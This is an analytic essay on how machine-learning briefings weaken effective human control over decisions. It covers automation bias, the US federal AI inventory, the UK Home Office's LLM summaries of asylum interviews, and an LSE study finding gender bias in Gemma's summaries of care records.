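# Machine learning briefings for human decisions and the risk of inadequate human control

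## What a machine-made briefing is and how it can weaken human control

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program extracts statistical patterns from many past examples, instead of following hand-written rules as older software did. Many organisations now use it to inform people who make decisions about other people, such as whether to grant a loan, hire an applicant or open an investigation. Before the person decides, the system provides a briefing, which can be a score, a recommendation, or a selection or summary of information. A system that produces briefings is a decision support system. The decision-maker is the person who formally takes the decision, such as a caseworker, judge, doctor or military commander.

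Engineers say that such an arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before the decision takes effect. That person can fill this role for years and still have very little effective control. Effective control requires that the decision-maker has the information, skill, time and authority to reject a wrong briefing, and does reject it.

### From data to decision

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a hypothetical loan officer assessing a small-business applicant. The applicant's income varies for legitimate reasons, and the officer thinks he will probably repay, but a scoring system labels him high-risk.

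Producing a label like that takes several steps. Developers collect records of past borrowers and mark each one as repaid or defaulted, which is called the training label. They then fit a model to find which features of a record tend to go with default. When a new application arrives, the model uses its details to estimate the probability of default. The software compares this estimate with a cut-off that somebody has chosen and puts a word on the screen. The officer sees the word but not the cut-off or the records of past borrowers, and unless someone has told her, she does not know that hardly any of those borrowers lived from gig work. She then approves or declines the application. Approving it against the label is called an override.

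Choosing a cut-off is as much a policy decision as an engineering one. In 2018, New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, planned a system with two cut-offs. One model, built from 12 million past claims, estimates the probability that the corporation should accept a new claim, and a second model rates the claim's complexity. The corporation sets the cut-off for each model, and so decides how many claims its staff will look at.

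A recommendation goes further than a score by naming an action or clearly implying one. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe software that marks a lung nodule as benign, which amounts to advice to discharge the patient without follow-up.

The newest kind of briefing is a summary from a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to generate text. An official with an hour to read a two-hundred-page report before a meeting might ask an LLM for the key points and read one page instead. The US State Department has an application called Northstar that monitors the media and helps staff prepare news summaries and brief senior officials more quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Look Beyond AI Pilots to Build Mission-Ready Capabilities* (2026).

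Summaries are harder to check than scores. The loan officer can check the label against the applicant's file, but a reader uses a summary in place of the source documents. The summary may leave something out, or it may contain a hallucination, a statement that reads as fact but is false or unsupported by the sources. Either way, the reader can find the error only by going back to those documents, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

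### Where bias gets in

Bias can enter at every one of these steps, and most of the entry points are out of the decision-maker's sight.

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends them money, so there is no repayment record for people whom past loan officers turned away. If those officers were unfair to some group, the training data will have few examples of that group's good borrowers, and the model will repeat the old judgement. Removing sex or ethnicity from the model does not fix this, because a postcode or a gap in employment can carry much of the same information. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget asks federal agencies only which demographic variables a model uses explicitly, on the form in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

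Even a well-built model goes wrong when its input records are bad. The inspector general for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examined five deployed systems that help the tax agency select its workload. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that, for four of them, the IRS had no documents showing that anyone had tested the quality of the data. Staff told the inspector general that their teams had checked the data and found it fit for use, so the missing documents do not prove that the data was bad. However, all five systems draw on a data warehouse whose internal web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

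After a model gathers the facts, it selects which ones to include and how to word them. "Irregular income" and "seasonal income" may describe the same bank statement, but an officer who reads only the first phrase starts with a different impression from one who reads only the second. A summary can also mislead without containing a false sentence, for example by mentioning two missed payments and omitting the hospital stay between them.

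The way a briefing is presented can affect how people judge it, even when the content is identical. In 1998, Dijkstra and colleagues gave 84 students the same reasoning, attributed either to an expert system or to a human adviser. The students rated it as more objective and rational when it was attributed to the computer. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on human monitoring of automation in 2010 and concluded that people over-rely on a system more when it recommends a specific action instead of supporting the analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. The loan officer's screen is poorly designed by that standard because it shows only a single label.

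### How far these systems have spread, and what the counts leave out

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory, which OMB published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026).

The growth rate is less certain than the total. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425. Its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had started to report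 research uses and had not much changed what it does. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses.

The inventory doesn't show how many of its 3,611 entries are briefings, because OMB's form has no field for whether a person makes a decision after reading the output. LLM summaries are probably the most common kind of briefing, and they are also the kind counted least accurately, because OMB lets agencies report a list of everyday uses collectively. The list includes summarising the key points of a lengthy report, writing first drafts of briefing materials, and searching agency information with a knowledge retrieval system. An agency where twenty offices do this can enter it once. Other figures suggest that these collective entries cover a lot of use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Generative AI Use and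 Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that the generative AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. FedScoop reports that an OMB official has since said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies have each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more.

The inventory omits other uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not report to it, other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, and most basic and applied research is exempt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 of the 126 active uses on the IRS's internal list in June 2025 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, and GAO judged even that list incomplete. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, and its officials told GAO they could not determine why none had appeared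 earlier. The inventory also lags. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026 and that its chief AI officer spoke of 139 approved uses later that year. The figure of 3,611 is therefore best read as a lower bound on federal uses of AI, and it does not estimate the number of federal briefings.

The inventory's "high-impact" category matters most for human control. It covers uses whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with serious consequences for people. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their effects and monitor them. Brookings counts 445 high-impact uses, 12.3% of the total. More than 85% of those in deployment lack some of the required information about risk.

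The "principal basis" test is hard to apply to a briefing, because a person always decides how to act on the output. Agencies classified 110 uses as presumed high-impact but found on inspection not to be, and many explained that the AI was not the principal basis. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, extended this reasoning to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM added that human oversight alone is not enough for the exemption, and that the official's own review must supply the justification for the decision.

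Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool that assesses, summarises and recommends candidates will logically have a large bearing on who gets the job. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine. Their objection looks right, partly because OPM's test assumes an independent review that busy officials may not carry out. An agency that has skipped the testing and monitoring has given up its best means of finding out whether they do.

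### Relying too much and too little

People can rely on briefings too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject the output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. In experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes discounted its advice even though it still outperformed them.

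Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission comes from following a wrong briefing. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire with an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% followed the advice, although cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automation can account for the mistake in about half of the pilots, not the full 75%. An error of omission comes from missing something the briefing left out or failed to flag. For example, a pilot on autopilot may let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

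Both kinds of error also occur outside the cockpit. Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, in part because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

An organisation will notice algorithm aversion much sooner than automation bias. Every unjustified override is logged, so a manager can count it, but nobody can tell an accepted briefing that was wrong from one that was right until the harm comes to light.

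### The control problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why telling people to pay more attention is not enough. The main irony she described is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may become, even as the operator's job is reduced to watching. Scholars who later applied her argument to machine learning call this the control problem and divide it into four difficulties.

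The capacity problem is that the person cannot follow what the system does. An organisation brings in a model because it weighs more factors, faster, than staff can, and then asks the staff to judge whether the result is acceptable. Bainbridge thought this task impossible. The attentional problem is that after roughly thirty minutes even a keen observer can no longer properly monitor a display that hardly changes. The attitudinal problem is that after a long run of good outputs the operator starts to assume the system is infallible and stops checking, especially when other work competes for her time. This differs from a lapse of attention because people let themselves turn to other tasks only once they believe they can safely leave the machine alone. The currency problem is that skills fade without use, so a caseworker who has read summaries for three years may no longer be good at reading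 files.

These difficulties reinforce each other, because people who cannot follow the calculation have more reason to trust it, and trusting it gives them less practice at working without it.

This suggests, against common sense, that supervision is hardest when a system is very good but not quite perfect, because it is right often enough to make people complacent and wrong often enough to do harm. People stay alert when a system is visibly poor, and experiments on monitoring generally find that they detect more failures as reliability drops. When a system is close to flawless and clearly better than a human expert, complacency hardly matters because there are so few errors left to catch. Few drivers, for example, supervise an automatic gearbox. On this view, an organisation with a high-stakes decision should either wait for near-perfect reliability or divide the task so that the machine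 handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and people do the rest. The New Zealand insurer's plan divides the task this way. Its system can accept claims but not decline them, and staff handle every doubtful case as ordinary work.

The evidence for this claim comes mostly from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants, and the reassuring half, that people stay alert to a poor system, may not hold for briefings. People stay alert only if they can tell that the system is poor. A driver finds out within seconds, but a loan officer who turns a good applicant away never does, and the same is largely true of anyone whose mistakes fall on people they don't see again. Telling people about errors doesn't reliably make them cautious either. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, and found that explaining why the aid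 might err increased their trust in it. People could well trust a mediocre briefing system as much as a good one deserves.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows when a briefing helps. Take a yes/no decision, so that rejecting a wrong briefing means giving the right answer. Let *a* be the accuracy of the system, *k* the share of correct briefings that the person accepts, and *c* the share of wrong briefings that she rejects. She and the system together are right when she accepts a correct briefing or rejects a wrong one, so the accuracy of the pair is

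*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose that she accepts 98% of correct briefings and catches 20% of wrong ones, and that she would be right 80% of the time without any briefing. Over 1,000 decisions, two systems of different quality give these results:

| Out of 1,000 decisions | *a* = 0.90 | *a* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct briefings accepted | 882 | 735 |
| Correct briefings rejected | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong briefings rejected | 20 | 50 |
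| Wrong briefings accepted | 80 | 200 |
| Right decisions with the briefing | 902 | 785 |
| Right decisions by the person alone | 800 | 800 |

The better system raises her accuracy from 0.80 to 0.902. The worse one lowers it to 0.785, although she behaves the same way with both. She breaks even when 0.98*a* + 0.20(1 − *a*) equals 0.80, which happens at an *a* of about 0.77. She could also break even with the worse system by catching 26% of its mistakes instead of 20%, so small gains in the rejection rate are worth pursuing.

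In the first column, the system alone would have been right 900 times, and the person adds two. An organisation could truthfully report that its people and its system together reach 90% accuracy while having next to no effective control. Overall accuracy can also rise as human control falls. Suppose the system's accuracy rises to 0.95 and the person's rejection rate falls to 0.05, as we would expect from the control problem. The pair is then right about 93% of the time, which is better than in either column of the table but worse than the system alone.

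If the person ignored the briefing and her mistakes were independent of the system's, *k* and *c* would both be 0.80. She would agree with four fifths of the correct briefings and disagree with four fifths of the wrong ones. In this example, the briefing raises *k* to 0.98 and lowers *c* to 0.20. Real values of *c* vary widely with the task and the setting. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, so the average could be 0.902 even if all 80 uncaught errors fell on gig workers.

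### What is wrong with automation bias

Because *c* measures outcomes, a low value does not show whether the person has done anything wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues take up that question. They separate two explanations that researchers have offered for automation bias. One is that people save effort by using the system's output instead of looking for themselves. The other is that they do look, but trust the system more than they should. This gives two types of bias. In the weak type, the decision-maker never consults the evidence that contradicts the briefing. In the strong type, she considers that evidence, and may even reach the right answer, but follows the briefing anyway.

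Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak automation bias is negligence, because the person should have checked the output and could have. Strong automation bias is deference, which they think is troubling for two further reasons. It interferes with the person's autonomy, since she either acts against her own belief or stops seeing herself as entitled to decide. It also defeats the purpose of having her there. If asked to justify the decision, she could say only that there was evidence against the output but the system has generally proved reliable. That is a reason to trust the system in general, but the person whose life the decision affects has a claim to reasons about the case. They even suggest that a mistake made this way in a matter of life and death is morally worse than the same mistake by a machine with openly delegated authority.

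A reviewer of the paper questioned whether strong automation bias exists. Someone who is unsure of her own judgement and knows that the system has a good record may be rational to defer to it. The main evidence for the bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the assisted estimates, as strong automation bias. But the experiment did not control for confidence, and a split of 38 to 29 is not far from what chance would give, so an expert could hardly have known beforehand whether switching would help.

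Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, regardless of how confident the person feels. Someone who is unsure of her own judgment may still trust the system too much. Their loan officer, for example, has little confidence in her own view of the applicant. She knows that the system's data contain too few gig workers, but she defers to it because it has worked well for her in the past. If that turns out to be a mistake, her self-doubt does not excuse it, because she had a specific reason to distrust this label.

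The example works, but only because of what she knows about the system's limits, which the pathologists may not have known. A game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024 provides better support. Players saw a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they had no advice and 44% did when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had the evidence and had read it correctly. Strong automation bias therefore probably exists, but it is unclear how common it is among professionals with real cases.

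The larger disagreement is over where to put the blame. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the European Union's main law on AI, finds that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Jovchevski and colleagues accept much of this. When an employer demands a long written justification for each override and none for agreement, staff learn to agree. Doctors who prescribe against NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk from opioids, can be flagged as overprescribers and may fear for their licences. A doctor who gives in to that pressure defers without misplaced trust in the system, and Jovchevski and colleagues do not call this automation bias.

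They also say that a person shows automation bias only if she could have recognised the contrary evidence with the expertise of her role and a reasonable amount of effort. If her employer gives her only seconds per case, or a screen from which she cannot reach the source documents, the fault lies with whoever set up the work. The same approval can therefore be the caseworker's negligence or her employer's, depending on the information and time she had.

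## Asylum interviews summarised for Home Office caseworkers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims and now gives its caseworkers two kinds of briefing written by an LLM. A caseworker has to weigh the applicant's account against evidence about conditions in the country the applicant fled, and there is a tool for each. A wrongful refusal may send the applicant back to torture or death.

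Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of an applicant's interview into a short document. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that answers a caseworker's question about a country by finding and summarising the relevant parts of the Home Office's own country reports. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sara Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

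Officially, neither tool replaces any reading. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told MPs that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim. They must also open the full country report and not rely on the search tool's summary of it. But the country reports are themselves summaries, and *Automating the Hostile Environment* (Open Rights Group, 2026) points out that the search tool therefore produces summaries of summaries, drawn almost entirely from Home Office documents that officials are slow to update. Applicants with unusual claims are the most likely to be disadvantaged by this.

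### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024. It picked decision-making units that were available, without seeking a representative sample, and compared caseworkers who had a tool with those who did not. Both groups logged their own cases.

| | Case Summarisation | Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
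| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Replies to the survey | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summaries cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts by 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved caseworkers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

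Users were fairly positive about the summaries. Of the 26 who replied in the first phase, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The evaluators discarded the six replies from the second phase as too few. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025) reported the 42% figure as fewer than half saying that they got the "correct information", which is more damaging than what users said.

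Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and withdrew them, and those cases went ahead as usual. Among users of the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. People have widely quoted that figure, but it appears to describe six people, because all the percentages fit a group of 26.

Nobody measured the accuracy of the search tool in the same way. Users reported that it gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that it represented the country reports accurately, and 5%, or about two people, were not. Only 54% would have kept using it.

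### Whether decision quality was unaffected

The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse. It had used Calibre, its system for recording quality checks, to review a sample of decisions from each group, and had judged a similar proportion sound in both. No reviewer attributed an unsound decision to the summarisation tool.

This finding applies only to briefings that a specialist had read and approved just before caseworkers received them, because the Home Office withdrew every briefing it knew to be wrong. The pilot therefore gives no estimate of the worked example's *c*, the share of wrong briefings that a person rejects. Some faults probably slipped past the specialists, but no one counted how often caseworkers spotted them. The Home Office could have measured this by giving caseworkers the withdrawn summaries on closed cases, where no applicant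 could be harmed, and counting how many of the errors they noticed.

The comparison was also too small to detect much. The Home Office did not publish the number of decisions it reviewed, but it was smaller than the number of logged cases. Even if it had reviewed every logged case, and about 60% of decisions in both groups were of acceptable quality, the groups would have had to differ by about 11 percentage points for the summarisation tool (334 cases against 95) and about 9 points for the search tool before the difference could be distinguished from chance. If a tool had made one decision in twenty unacceptable, the comparison would very probably have missed it.

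The quality checks on asylum decisions may themselves be unreliable. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (Tuckett, 2026), reports that senior caseworkers rated only 38% of technical specialists' assessments of decisions satisfactory in the 12 months to October 2025. The share was lower the year before, which covered both phases of the summarisation pilot. Some units were not doing these second checks at all. If the pilot's reviewers were no more reliable, their mistakes would have tended to make the two groups look alike even if they differed.

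The evaluators assessed over-reliance by asking interviewees about it. None of the 11 people they interviewed about the summarisation tool felt that it had influenced their decisions. The evaluators added that it could not do so because it replaces no stage of the process, but this describes only the official procedure. A caseworker who skims the transcript because she has read the summary is unlikely to tell her employer, and one whose first impression came from the summary may not know it. The interviews are therefore poor evidence about automation bias, though they are decent evidence about whether caseworkers liked the tool.

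So the pilot does support a modest conclusion, which is that nothing dramatic went wrong when caseworkers used summaries that specialists had vetted.

### Saving time while reading everything

Ministers have said that the summary saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read every document, but these claims are hard to reconcile. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Sam Illingworth (2026), who went through the Home Office's disclosures for his newsletter, points out that the time saved was time spent reviewing the transcript. He concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record.

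I would not go quite that far — a summary can save time honestly.

A caseworker who knows the outline of a story reads the details faster, and one who conducted the interview weeks ago may need only a reminder. A review time of 49 minutes allows about a minute a page for a 50-page transcript, which is enough to read it. But the same self-reported figure could also result if some caseworkers read everything while others read the summary and searched for a few passages, so it does not show whether every caseworker read the full transcript.

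The design of the summaries makes them harder to check than they need to be. In the pilot, they gave no references to the transcript. The designers left these out to keep the tool simple, and some users said that they saved little time as a result. If a summary dates an arrest to 2019 and the caseworker suspects it was 2017, she has to search the transcript to find out. References would not help if the summary left the arrest out, because only someone who read the transcript or remembered the interview would notice.

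Tuckett found that 882 Home Office caseworkers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. Some claims must therefore pass to people who did not attend the interview and have no memory of it.

Caseworkers who stay work under considerable pressure. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of caseworkers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Managers raised the productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the core units was meeting its quality target. A Home Office team separately sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. The summarisation tool did not cause these problems, since it was not yet in general use. They are still relevant to whether caseworkers have the skill and time that effective control requires, because requiring them to read everything does not give them either.

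### Roll-out without the specialists' check

The evaluators recommended that the Home Office fix the known limitations before a full roll-out, monitor the tools continuously in the early stages and evaluate them again afterwards. The search tool reached all units by July 2025. The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, about three months later than planned.

On 10 April, an MP asked for the tools' error rates, and ten days later Norris replied with the figures from the 2024 pilot. Norris was also asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In reply, Norris cited the general quality checks, which cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents. The tool was already live when Norris said that the approach to evaluation and feedback was still "being set out".

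The Home Office no longer vets every summary, as it did in the pilot. Its specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's news report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026). Nearly all summaries must therefore reach caseworkers unchecked.

Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 summaries checked by specialists were about 0.3% of the total, assuming the Home Office processed some 70,000 cases in those months. The 70,000 figure looks too high, because the number of claims awaiting a first decision had fallen below 50,000 in November 2025. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, but even if it produced only 20,000, the specialists checked about 1% of them.

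Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures do not account for the other 19. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries again because they had failed or been flagged, and failed 30 of them (15% of the original sample). Open Rights Group compares both percentages with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the tool does worse in live use.

That may be right, but the two tests were different. A live summary fails if specialists don't find it useful for getting oriented in the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. In the pilot, specialists could withdraw a summary for missing information. The live test is therefore more lenient about omissions, and it may be stricter about usefulness.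 If the sample was random, 30 failures in 203 would also be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 20%. The safest reading is that the tool has not visibly improved since the pilot, and that caseworkers now receive the faulty summaries that specialists used to withdraw.

We still don't know whether caseworkers notice bad summaries. They can report one to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of even 5,000 summaries were unfit, caseworkers would have seen 750 unfit summaries. They may well have spotted many of these and worked from the transcript instead, since they can reject a summary without sending an email. The inbox is therefore close to useless as a measure of *c*, but the Home Office has published nothing better.

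Oversight of the search tool has weakened. In April 2026, Norris told MPs that specialists were still testing it, although caseworkers had no standard operating procedure for using it. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. The Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask the tool, so it could still audit the answers.

### Whether applicants should see their summaries

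In March 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson set out the legal case against the Home Office's practice in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group. Their starting point is that both tools write new text instead of indexing the original, and so can leave out facts that the caseworker has a legal duty to consider.

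The barristers' firmest conclusion is that failing to tell applicants about the Home Office's use of AI on their claims is likely to be unlawful. They argue that procedural fairness gives applicants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to receive the summaries.

Most of the other conclusions depend on what happens in practice. If a caseworker relies on a summary rather than the transcript, and the summary omits relevant evidence, she has failed to take that evidence into account and her decision may be open to challenge. If a summary misstates an applicant's personal data, the Home Office breaches data protection law. The Home Office also has a duty to make adequate enquiries into the tools' accuracy and whether they discriminate, and the barristers saw a significant risk of breach if it does not. The barristers also doubted that, where an applicant fears torture,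 an assessment without proper safeguards would be rigorous enough for the European Convention on Human Rights.

Alsherif and Deen later summarised the opinion as finding that the tools themselves are "likely unlawful", which is stronger than what the barristers wrote. The barristers also worked from public documents, for a client that campaigns on the issue. They assumed, for instance, that the search tool gives no references to its sources, but users in the pilot reported that it does.

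Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* (2026) quotes the Home Office's public reply that AI "will not decide asylum claims". This does not address the complaint, which was about what the human decision-maker reads. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a tech rights group, had told Context a year earlier that a human in the loop is little protection if that person bases the decision on an inaccurate summary.

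The Home Office told MPs in *Asylum*, another written answer from April 2026, that it gives claimants no details of its processes or tools and that introducing AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed in August that the department does not specifically tell applicants about the use of AI.

There is a reasonable case for not showing applicants the summaries. Applicants can already correct the record of their interview, and if the caseworker reads that record in full, a mistake in the summary does no harm. Sending out summaries for comment would also probably take more time than they save. But this defence depends on caseworkers reading the full record, and the pilot did not test whether they do. If summaries sway decisions even slightly, the case for showing them to applicants becomes very strong, because an applicant knows what she said and can see at once if the summary leaves out the worst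 thing that happened to her.

### Scrutiny since June 2026

Tuckett's report came out in June 2026, but his inspection ended in December 2025, before the summarisation tool went live. He did cover the search tool, and found that its "effectiveness and reliability were varied". According to a quotation in *Großbritannien* (2026), an article in the partisan Austrian weekly ZurZeit, his inspectors also found evidence that staff had improperly used the general-purpose AI assistants Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. This suggests that some caseworkers will hand over more of the job than the official tools allow, but it doesn't show how many. EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* (2026) reports that the Home Office accepted all three of his recommendations. They concern culture, quality and feedback, and none is specifically about AI.

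A dedicated inspection may follow. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses next year's inspection topics. The inspectorate would not confirm which topics it is considering. The legal opinion gave applicants arguments for challenging the decisions on their claims in court, but no such case was publicly known by late October 2026.

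The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations of both tools. It does not plan an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", even though every asylum caseworker now has them.

It is also unclear whether the tools have sped up the system. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, questioned the government's efficiency claims. By its analysis, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could easily account for both changes, so they are not evidence that the summaries slow down decisions. Still, they show that saving 23 minutes on a transcript does not necessarily mean an applicant gets a decision sooner.

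## Gender bias in summaries of care records

A specialist who compares a summary with its source, as the Home Office's specialists did in the asylum pilots, can find a wrong date or a missing arrest. This check misses some biases because they show up only across many summaries. The best evidence of such a bias comes from adult social care in England, where local councils decide, based on need, how much help an older or disabled person gets with daily life.

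Care files can span decades, and people have suffered avoidable harm because a worker did not know about something in the file. Summarizing the file with an LLM is an obvious remedy. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), tested whether such summaries treat men and women alike.

### The gender-swap method

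Rickman used the free-text descriptions of people that social workers wrote in one London council's needs assessments between 2010 and 2020. He dropped notes of under 200 or over 500 words, and notes that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. He then had an LLM swap the gender in each note, changing Mrs Smith to Mr Smith or the reverse, and leave everything else the same. A program compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and he discarded any pair that no longer matched in length. This left notes on 617 people, whose average age was 82.

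The method uses a definition called counterfactual fairness, under which a system treats a woman fairly if its output would have been the same had she been a man in otherwise identical circumstances. It compares summaries of two versions of one note that differ only in the person's gender. Both versions describe the same needs, so if the summaries differ consistently by gender, the difference comes from the model. Comparing summaries of different men's and women's records cannot test this, because the men may be sicker.

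Four models summarised both versions of every note. Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, served as benchmarks, and Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 were released in 2024. Each model summarised each version at six maximum lengths, so the 617 notes produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives the number of pairs as 29,616, but that is the number of individual summaries.

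### How Gemma's summaries differed

Rickman first measured sentiment, using two programs that rate how positive or negative a sentence is. He excluded a third because it scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently, which meant it was itself biased. Both programs rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women. This works against women, because a more positive description in a care record suggests that someone needs less help. But the sentiment scores alone would be weak evidence, because the gaps were small (about 4 percentage points in the share of positive sentences on one program, and under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the other) and the two programs hardly agreed on which summaries were positive.

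For the second, more informative measure, Rickman listed terms for four themes and counted how often each model used them. In the original notes, each term appeared equally often for both genders.

| Terms used in summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
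| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no statistically significant differences.

Finally, he compared how often individual words appeared. In Gemma's summaries, "disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. "Despite" was more common for women, often in a sentence about how well a woman was managing despite her impairments. Llama 3 again showed no significant difference for any word.

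In one pair of records, the subject is 84 and lives alone. Gemma's summary of the male version mentions "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while its summary of the female version reads, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, one summary describes a man who went to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the other, based on the same notes, describes a woman with "health complications".

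Rickman interprets the results as showing that Gemma was more direct about men's needs and made women's sound milder. The word counts support the first claim slightly better than the second. "Able" was also more common for men, by 848 to 689, so Gemma stated more plainly both what men could do and what they could not. For women, it more often described the document, with openings such as "The text describes". The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Such openings use up words in a tightly limited summary, which may partly explain why Gemma left out women's illnesses.

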